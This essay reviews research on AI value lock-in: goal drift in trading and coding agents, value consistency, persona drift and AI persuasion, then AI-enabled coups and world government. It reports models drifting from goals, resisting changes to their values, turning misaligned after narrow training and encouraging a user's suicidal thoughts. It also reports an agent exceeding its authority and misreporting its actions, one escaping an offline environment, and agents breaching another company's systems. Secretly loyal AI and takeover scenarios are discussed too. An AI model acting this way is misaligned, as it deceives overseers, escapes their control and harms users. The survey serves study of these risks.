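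A harder version tested whether a model would start treating a means as an end. The model first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back once the fund was large enough. A ruler's AI would face a similar task if he told it to win power now and build churches later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 rounds of making money, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few old shares. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell shares than by buying the wrong ones.

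Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of earlier rounds. When they replaced it with a single token repeated thousands of times, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's own past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. They suspect that models imitate the pattern of their past behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive.

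In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original test on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The 2025 models all kept to the goal almost perfectly through 30 rounds of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving away from it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Human officials also pick up habits from their predecessors' files, and an institution that relied on fresh copies of a trusted mind would have to be careful about which records it let them read.

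In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Such persistence might suit a ruler who wants his first order obeyed forever, but it would be a problem if he changed his mind.

Drift is hard to catch because each step can look sensible. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes it as emerging "gradually from locally plausible actions" and proposes training a second AI system to detect and correct drift while the first one works.

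### When instructions conflict with training

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write software: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each received 12 programming requests and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the model to pass on customer records in full to keep the data useful, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them. In some runs, the code comments included arguments against the rule.

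GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule to pass on full records when the comments appealed to privacy, but they almost never broke the privacy rule when the comments appealed to usefulness. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest violations, by contrast, were of the privacy rule. In a test of speed against security, GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule that favoured speed, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs.

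GPT-5 mini drifted from the programmer's rule for speed towards a value that its training had probably given it, so its behaviour is also evidence that trained values can outlast instructions. Arike and colleagues similarly found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. If a tyrant only gave new orders to a model that somebody else had trained, it might gradually stop following them. To make his preferences last, he would probably need to control the training.

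Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small programs that forced a choice between two options. Their results don't show how a model would behave if its instructions conflicted with a value that training had instilled less strongly.

### Do values stay the same from one question to the next?

A model could follow its instructions through a long task without having consistent values of its own. To find out whether it has any, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

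P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Here Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the gap equals the combined spread below the line, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. The largest models produced such cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models' values were also more alike, perhaps because the models had learned from much the same text. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

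Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these reversals, especially when their strongest preferences were reversed. This fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals. But the result concerns stated choices, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist being changed. Arike and colleagues cite stronger evidence from 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values although no prompt told it to.

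Other researchers doubt that these methods measure anything so stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions, varying only the order of the answer options and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey. Khan and colleagues also report that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. A model that has to pick one of two options may seem to prefer it even when it has no preference.

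Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' values depend on the task. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The implied exchange rate between two outcomes, such as a life saved and a sum of money, was typically about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.

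This affects the finding about models protecting their values. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other three contexts. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos Preview, also reported in April 2026 that the model's preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how.

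Trhlik and colleagues didn't determine whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what the reader wanted to hear. Either would cause trouble for a ruler who delegated fine judgements. A stable broad ranking might be enough if he only wanted to avoid nuclear war, but if he wanted a particular balance between temples and hospitals, his AI might strike a different one when drafting a budget than when writing a speech. Because the shifts were systematic, he could reduce the problem by always asking in the same way, though he would still have to decide which way brought out the values he meant to preserve. Using a larger model may not help, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the least.

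### Further training and long conversations

A language model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it, so restarting the model removes any drift that occurred during a task. The parameters change only when someone trains the model again, which a ruler would have to do whenever he wanted his AI to learn a new job.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more than the trainer intends. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice, although nothing in the training mentioned these subjects. It gave such answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never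 did. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned how to write insecure code and also something about the character of an assistant who would do so secretly.

A secret police force that trained its AI officers to deceive suspects might accidentally make them more willing to deceive the ruler too. Betley and colleagues did not test anything like this, but their result suggests that loyalty tests after each round of specialist training would have to cover all of a model's values.

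A model's character can also shift during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models with public parameters: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost, and while it behaved as an ordinary assistant. They used the difference between the average activity in the two cases to measure how close a model was to its usual character at any moment.

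Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations on each of four kinds of subject. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user in distress. A model that was out of character was not always dangerous, but it was more likely to answer harmful requests, especially if it was playing a demon rather than an angel.

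A model's position on the scale depended mainly on the user's latest message, not on its earlier position. In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, this looks more like a settled disposition under a passing influence than a lasting change. The difference may be small in practice if one party keeps steering the conversation the same way. Lu and colleagues partly prevented the shift by keeping the measured activity from falling below its usual level. On a set of prompts designed to bring out harmful characters, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without making the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

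### Models that go beyond their instructions

Developers have recently reported a different problem, in which a model pursues its task so persistently that it ignores limits on its methods. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation.

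At the same time, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and continue refining the underlying model.

Other OpenAI systems have also crossed boundaries. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a different research model reached a public chatbot on 20 September while training in an environment that was supposed to be offline. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Digital Trends describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test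 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete their assignment.

In the trading experiments, models drifted from the assigned goal, whereas here they may have pursued it at the expense of everything else their principal wanted. Either failure could harm a ruler. If he told an AI to keep the capital calm, it might eventually stop following the order, or it might carry it out by imprisoning his family.

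Most of what is public about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from an interview with the Wall Street Journal, and the press reports don't cover how often the model overstepped. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision is some evidence that the problem was serious. The case also shows that newer models don't necessarily follow instructions better. A ruler without rivals could choose a more obedient and less persistent model, but a company whose customers want difficult jobs finished has more reason to tolerate some overstepping.

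### From hours to centuries

None of these failures shows that stable delegation is impossible. Developers built these models to be useful to millions of people with different aims, so the models have to adapt to whoever is talking. A ruler who wanted permanence would train models for a different purpose. Clearer instructions reduced drift in the trading test, and less than a year later, newer models showed almost no drift in the original version of the test. Developers can already make the exact copies that the Forethought scheme relies on.

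Success in these tests is equally weak evidence of how a model would behave over very long periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong shares in 240 runs. Even if those runs were independent and equally difficult, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent per run, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model would have less than one chance in 100,000 of completing 1,000 similar tasks without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

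Researchers could do that many runs in parallel. The results would be most useful to an institution that started a fresh copy for each decision, because its work would be many short tasks much like those in the test. They would be less useful for a system that kept learning for centuries. Parallel tests also cover only the questions and arguments their designers can think of. The founders of an institution could test its judges on simulated statues today, but not on an invention that nobody will imagine for another 500 years.

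## Would reflection lead the powerful to the same values?

Suppose one dictator wants the whole galaxy to serve his god and another wants it to serve his nation. If a thousand years of honest thought would lead both to the same conclusions, it matters much less which of them wins, as long as the winner does that thinking before he does anything irreversible. If they would still disagree just as much, the outcome depends on the values the winner starts with.

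In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely. A surprising number of people who read their drafts disagreed, and thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

### What convergence would require

Convergence in this sense requires most people with power to form an accurate view of what makes the future good and to care enough to act on it. A ruler may reason his way to a false view, or he may accept that he should free his prisoners but not do it. He may also be right and willing to act but unable to, because an earlier ruler has already locked in something worse or because competition determines what happens.

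The motive also has to be a wish to do whatever is best, like that of the ruler who wanted the true religion to prevail, whether or not it was his own. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this motive is rare and that most people want more of the things they like, including their own power. Few people would cancel a partner's birthday present because they suspected that endless ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers instead.

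### Information, human nature and wealth

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and advanced AI could settle many such questions. It might also be much better at philosophy than we are. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bostrom's view that even our most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of philosophy. But better information leads people to agree only if they already share the same basic aims. The two dictators could agree on every fact about the galaxy and still want to fill it with different things.

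Almost everyone seems to want health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for nearly any purpose, so people's agreement about them is weak evidence of what they would do once they had plenty of all three. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants both favour curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might design minds in unvarying bliss, and the second might consider those minds worthless because they hardly want anything.

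Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a long walk. If two people leave the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart, they will be less than two metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. People may agree now only because humanity has done very little moral reflection so far.

Great wealth might make rulers more generous, because a ruler's second palace pleases him less than his first, while the thousandth hospital helps as many patients as the first. If he would rather fund hospitals once he has spent $100 billion on himself, he will give away 90 per cent of a $1 trillion fortune and 99.9 per cent of a $100 trillion fortune. But the extra money could instead go to any other desire that never runs out, such as a desire for ever more shrines to himself. The very rich also aren't this generous today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield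 about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

Past moral progress looks like better evidence that reflection leads people to the same values, but it has several possible explanations. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. People may have been gradually finding the truth. But the changes may also have happened because liberal societies did better in industrial economies, or because a single wave of liberal ideas spread when different ideas could easily have spread instead. Some of the agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

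### With and without moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, careful thinkers from very different backgrounds might discover the same moral truths, much as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. But they might not act on those truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the true morality, if there is one, would strike most people as strange and might require great sacrifices. If believing a moral claim automatically moves people to act, a ruler may avoid learning claims that would require him to give up his wealth. If it doesn't, he may learn them without changing his behavior.

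If there are no moral truths, agreement would have to come from the people themselves, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that human nature is specific enough to produce it. Even two people who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which kinds of mind feel the most happiness and which experiences are best. If each would devote most of the universe's resources to one precise kind of experience, each may think the other's plan would waste nearly everything.

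This argument depends on their assumption that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. MacAskill now estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value. If instead any free, peaceful and rich society would be nearly as good as possible, a near-best future requires much less agreement about values, and there is more reason to hope that reflection would produce it.

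### When the order of arguments matters

Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how he reflects. Suppose a ruler thinks that 30 per cent of his empire's surplus should go to foreigners. He is about to hear three arguments:

1. Foreigners suffer just as his subjects do, so they should get at least 50 per cent.
2. Everyone counts equally and most people are foreigners, so they should get at least 75 per cent.
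3. His subjects produced the surplus, so foreigners should get at most 10 per cent.

He is fairly open-minded, but he dismisses as absurd any argument that would move his figure by more than 25 points at once. If he hears the arguments in the order above, he moves to 50 and then to 75, and by then the argument about who produced the surplus looks absurd. If he hears that argument first, he moves to 10, and the other two look absurd. Either way, he has heard the same arguments and made no factual mistake, and going over them again would not change his figure.

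Three of the six orders eventually lead him to 75 per cent and the other three to 10 per cent. If an institution briefed six copies of him, each in a different order, and took a vote, as in the Forethought scheme for removing random differences, the vote would be tied. More openness wouldn't solve the problem either, because if he never dismissed an argument, his view would swing back and forth each time he went over the arguments. To stop, he would have to decide how much weight each one deserved, and rulers who start with different values may weigh them differently.

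The example proves only that the order of the arguments can matter. If the arguments for one conclusion are far better than the rest, most orders may lead to that conclusion.

Some philosophers hold that a person should value whatever an ideal version of that person would value, for example one who knew all the facts and had thought everything through. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that this gives a single answer. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will be glad that it changed her, but before reading it she may regard the change as brainwashing. An ideal version of her that had read everything would have read the novel too, and so would have become an egoist.

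She could choose which procedure makes a self ideal, but she may be torn about that too, or choose badly. She could ask what procedure her ideal self would choose, but then she must already know which self is ideal. It is not enough that the self a procedure produces would approve of the procedure, because a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

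Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to match the self they would become in ideal conditions, and at some point have to decide who to be. He allows that different procedures for reflection might agree on a good deal. For instance, hardly any of his possible ideal selves would devote the universe to eating bricks. For the lock-in argument, Carlsmith's conclusion means that a ruler who promises to follow the results of reflection still has influence over them, and may determine much of the result by choosing what he reads, who advises him and when he stops.

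### A ruler without critics

MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on critics, and a sole ruler can avoid them. Slaves, women and minorities gained rights partly because they argued, protested and went on strike. A ruler whose workers and soldiers are machines can ignore all of that. He also has no equals whose disapproval would lose him trade or allies, so the kind of pressure that changed the Mormon Church would not affect him.

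Some of the hardest questions concern beings who could not object under any government. Chickens cannot organise, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complained about servitude. Democracy has less of an advantage over dictatorship in protecting such beings, because under either system someone has to care about them without being pressured to.

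AI advisers could in theory supply the missing critics. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A dictator could likewise tell his AI advisers to reflect for a million years on how best to honour his god, and forbid them to question whether the god exists. If they reached an unwelcome conclusion anyway, he might not understand their reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

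### Human takeover and AI takeover

Reflection might fail to lead humans to the same values, or it might lead many kinds of mind to them, including AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill find either outcome more plausible than the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems. They argue that if shared human preferences are too vague to produce agreement, any agreement must come from something stronger, such as the quality of the arguments, and this might also work on AI systems and aliens.

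If we can't rely on reflection, a ruler's starting values matter, and a human's would not obviously be better than an AI's. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively suggests that an AI seizing the world would be less bad than a person using AI to do so. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and that ordinary life still rewards selfishness that nobody notices. Developers, he adds, reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them much more closely than a society can watch its members.

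But an AI that seizes power is unlikely to be average, so the average AI is the wrong comparison. Suppose we score minds from 0 to 100 on how good their values are. Humans average 50, and most are within 10 points of that. AI systems average 60, but we know so little about them that we can only say most are within 30 points of that. If only minds that score below 40 seize power, and the scores follow a bell curve, the humans who seize power average about 35 and the AI systems that do so average about 22, even though AI systems score higher overall.

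Davidson thinks an argument of this form overstates the danger from AI. Whether a mind seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. Developers might give an AI kind aims but fail to make it accept correction. He shares MacAskill's low opinion of would-be dictators and thinks they are more likely than an AI to act from sadism or revenge. But once their power was secure, they would have less to gain from mistreating others.

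He adds that his comparison may not hold for future AI systems, because they will probably get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward results, such as writing software. That training could leave them with drives to finish tasks and use resources efficiently. If an AI with those drives ruled the world, it might do almost nothing of value to people.

Many replies in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* are about how hard alignment is. One commenter argues that training cannot distinguish a kind AI from a clever AI that behaves kindly until it has the power to stop. If so, the good behavior of current systems is little evidence of how a system capable of taking over would behave. Another points out that trained systems often pursue goals different from the ones their trainers intended, and that such goals could easily lead to human extinction,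 which almost no competent human wants. An opponent replies that no human has yet had enough power to replace everyone else with something he liked better. Hitler depended on other people's cooperation in a way that a ruler served by AI might not.

One commenter expects a human dictator to treat the people around him worst and to care little about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Another replies that an ambitious ruler would not leave other galaxies alone, because he could use their energy to stay alive longer.

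Davidson's comparison is a reason not to assume that human control is good in itself. The support for his conclusion is much weaker. He called the work a rough research note, and it relies on how AI systems from early 2025 behaved in conversation. More recent cases of AI agents leaving their test environments suggest that good behavior in conversation does not guarantee restraint.

### Bargaining without agreement

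People who never agree may still be able to trade. Suppose one group wants comfortable human societies and would be almost fully satisfied with the Milky Way, while a second wants as many happy minds as possible, wherever they are. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such trades are the most likely route to a very good future, and that even a small minority might achieve a great deal through them. AI could help by finding possible deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

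Some goods can serve two sets of values at once. A group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might create minds that are both blissful and wise. Trade is harder when each side wants as much as possible of its own version of the same thing. Two groups that care about worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares about forests.

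Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could cancel out much of the benefit of trade. The people with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose the most to them.

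A dictatorship removes most of the gains from trade, because the dictator already owns whatever others might offer him. It also reduces the number of views that have any power. If one person in a hundred holds the best view, and power belongs to one person chosen at random, the best view has a 1 per cent chance of having any power. If 100 randomly chosen people share power, the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is more than 99.9 per cent. Real rulers are not a random sample, and the people who fight their way to the top may be especially unlikely to hold the best view. Majority rule doesn't fully solve these problems, because a majority can ban something it hardly cares about even if a minority values it above everything else.

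### How persuasive are AI advisers?

A ruler who reflects with the help of AI may be talking to something very good at changing his mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

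The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people by a further 4.6. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. This reduced its lead to 4.1 points.

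The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as they did. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

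In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Like the survey answers in Kiley and Vaisey's research, opinions mostly returned to where they had been. But a ruler who consulted the same adviser every day might not have time to return to his old views.

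These were conversations between strangers about public policy, and the people persuaded were not rulers with deep convictions, so the results are weak evidence on whether an AI could make a zealot give up his religion. They do suggest that whoever trains a ruler's AI adviser could gain influence over him. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if every side in a dispute used the same few AI systems, the companies that decide which positions those systems argue for could gain power.

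### Flattery and feedback

A ruler who distrusts other people's AI could have one trained to his own taste, but he might then hear little but his own opinions. If he rewards the answers he likes, training will favour advisers that please him. Davidson mentions a related risk, that developers will increasingly reward very capable systems for making their work look better than it is. Courtiers have flattered kings too, but they could see that the king sometimes suffered for it, and one of them might eventually say so. An AI adviser trained only on the ruler's approval would have no such reason to speak up.

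Flattery might strengthen a ruler's convictions without changing them. He tells the adviser what he thinks, it agrees in better prose, and he counts its agreement as independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models this kind of double counting. In the model, a number of people and one AI are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making measurements of their own and also consults the AI, which forms its view from theirs. If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, then everyone becomes confident of a false answer whenever

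(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the left side is 4, so the group's confidence comes back from the AI four times as strong. That confidence soon outweighs any new measurements, and errors in the early measurements become permanent. If the left side is below 1, this feedback dies out and everyone eventually finds the truth.

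For a ruler alone with his adviser, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the two weights must exceed 1. That requires a lot of trust between two people, but a ruler might reasonably trust a superintelligent adviser more than himself, and he might have trained it to accept whatever he said. If 100 of his officials used the same adviser, weights just above 0.1 would be enough to mislead the whole group.

The model leaves out much that could break the loop, such as people checking facts with each other or an AI learning from something other than its users. The evidence that the loop exists is also limited. Qiu, He and colleagues, who built the model, used a small language model to simulate both 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and the authority they consulted. In one run about the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began in two camps and held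 almost the same view after 200 rounds. But real people may not defer to an authority as readily as a language model instructed to trust it.

Qiu and colleagues also studied records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found sudden, lasting falls in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out, as they would expect if the loop were real. In some cases, though, variety increased over time. New versions may also attract different users or different tasks, so the falls are only suggestive evidence of the loop. Earlier experiments they cite found that AI could reduce the diversity of people's opinions and amplify their biases, but many of these used artificial tasks such as sorting images.

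### Learning and manipulation

An adviser that never changed a ruler's mind would be useless for reflection, so the ruler needs some way to tell learning from manipulation. He can check whether a new factual belief is true, but he has no such check on his values if there are no moral truths or he can't recognise them.

Carlsmith considers a test under which a method of persuasion is suspect if it could have convinced someone of anything. By this standard, the AI systems in the persuasion experiments look suspicious, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. But the test would also count against some harmless attachments, since most people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there. And it would miss the novel that turns readers into egoists, because that novel persuades through its content.

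As further precautions, a ruler could have an adviser trained by his opponents answer each argument, slow both advisers to a pace at which he can check their claims, and wait a year before acting on a change of mind. The effects in the experiments faded quickly, so waiting might remove much of the influence that comes from sheer volume. He could also say in advance which kinds of influence he would accept, as Parfit's nobleman might have done with his wife. He would then have agreed beforehand to any change that passed all these tests, so it would not be value drift.

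But these precautions protect only a ruler who wants them. A ruler who enjoys agreement can dismiss the opposing adviser, and if AI also runs his police and army, there may be nobody else who can reinstate the adviser.

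## Could one group hold power long enough, and how likely is that?

The fifth premise of the lock-in argument is that a ruler with machine police and soldiers, who can dismiss anyone who disagrees with him, could stay in power long enough to shape the distant future. He would have to take power first, then keep it for millions of years, whereas invaders, heirs and disloyal soldiers ended most past regimes within decades or centuries.

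### Taking power without supporters

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get what it wants even if others resist. No individual has ever had much of this power without help. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will obey him and officials who will keep working the next day, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret less than 1 per cent of the time with 500 people and about 90 per cent of the time with ten.

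In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him, and the government and army might adopt them without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and build weapons faster than anyone could respond.

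But a plotter of this kind has to trust his AI. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, points out that the plotter can't easily rely on people to control the AI while he is using it to stop needing people. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have made it much easier for it to take power itself. The commenter adds that if AI systems conquered a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

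Power could also concentrate gradually, and Hadshar warned about this as well as coups in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. *Extreme power concentration* describes how AI could give immense power to the people who control it simply by replacing everyone else, producing states less accountable and more stable than any before them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if human labour lost its value, some people would still own capital and earn a large income from it. This is a reason to doubt that humans as a whole would become powerless, but it is less reassuring about lock-in because the owners would be a small fraction of humanity.

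### From a lead in AI to a world government

A group that controls only one country can lose power if a rival invades. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could end up governing the whole world, even if nobody had planned it. The project has to decide what its AGI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research so much that it soon produces superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the board controls that too. The board might then be able to automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Whether to give power back would be the board's choice.

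Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its government starts with far more force and can take it over. A government's own project doesn't face that risk, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless they also received the AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop this way, especially if it included every country in the chip supply chain.

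MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could soon become decisive, because AI that improves AI research would make progress accelerate. In a made-up example, two projects start six months apart, and each takes 12 months to double its AI's capability, then 6 months to double it again, then 3, and so on. By 22½ months after the leader starts, its AI has improved 16-fold, while the follower's has improved less than fourfold. If capability instead doubled every 12 months throughout, the leader's AI would stay only about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's.

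This kind of acceleration has to end at some point. If it ended at 16-fold, the follower would catch up six months later. The leader would therefore have only a few months to disarm the follower or block its research, and would have to be willing to do so before it was certain of winning.

Hanson doubts that anyone will get so far ahead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality would not help much either, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Until recently, people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time.

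The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In an online discussion of the paper, Matthew Barnett replies that taking over the world requires more ability as technology advances. He argues that a very intelligent agent would not have overwhelming power in a world full of very intelligent agents, just as inventing a gun does not make someone very powerful if other people can have guns too. He also expects powerful groups to prefer trade to conquest in most cases, because war is risky and destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain.

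Barnett's first point is strong if rivals are never more than slightly behind, but it becomes weak if one project's AI improves 16-fold before the next project's improves fourfold. Nobody has measured how fast AI would improve once it did most AI research itself, so the disagreement is unresolved. His second point matters less if the leader could disarm the others without bloodshed, since the losses from fighting are what make trade more attractive.

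### Governing the whole world

If one institution became dominant, Finnveden and colleagues think it could stay dominant until it met aliens or ran out of usable energy. It would use aligned AI for everything it depended on, including the army, power stations and factories, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. Its opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could watch for this with more AI systems than there were people.

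They estimate the cost of an extreme version, in which a separate AI watches each person constantly. In 2022, renting eight powerful AI chips, which together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After two decades, the cost would be about $19 trillion a year at the slower rate and about $8 billion a year at the faster rate. An economy run by AI would probably also be much richer.

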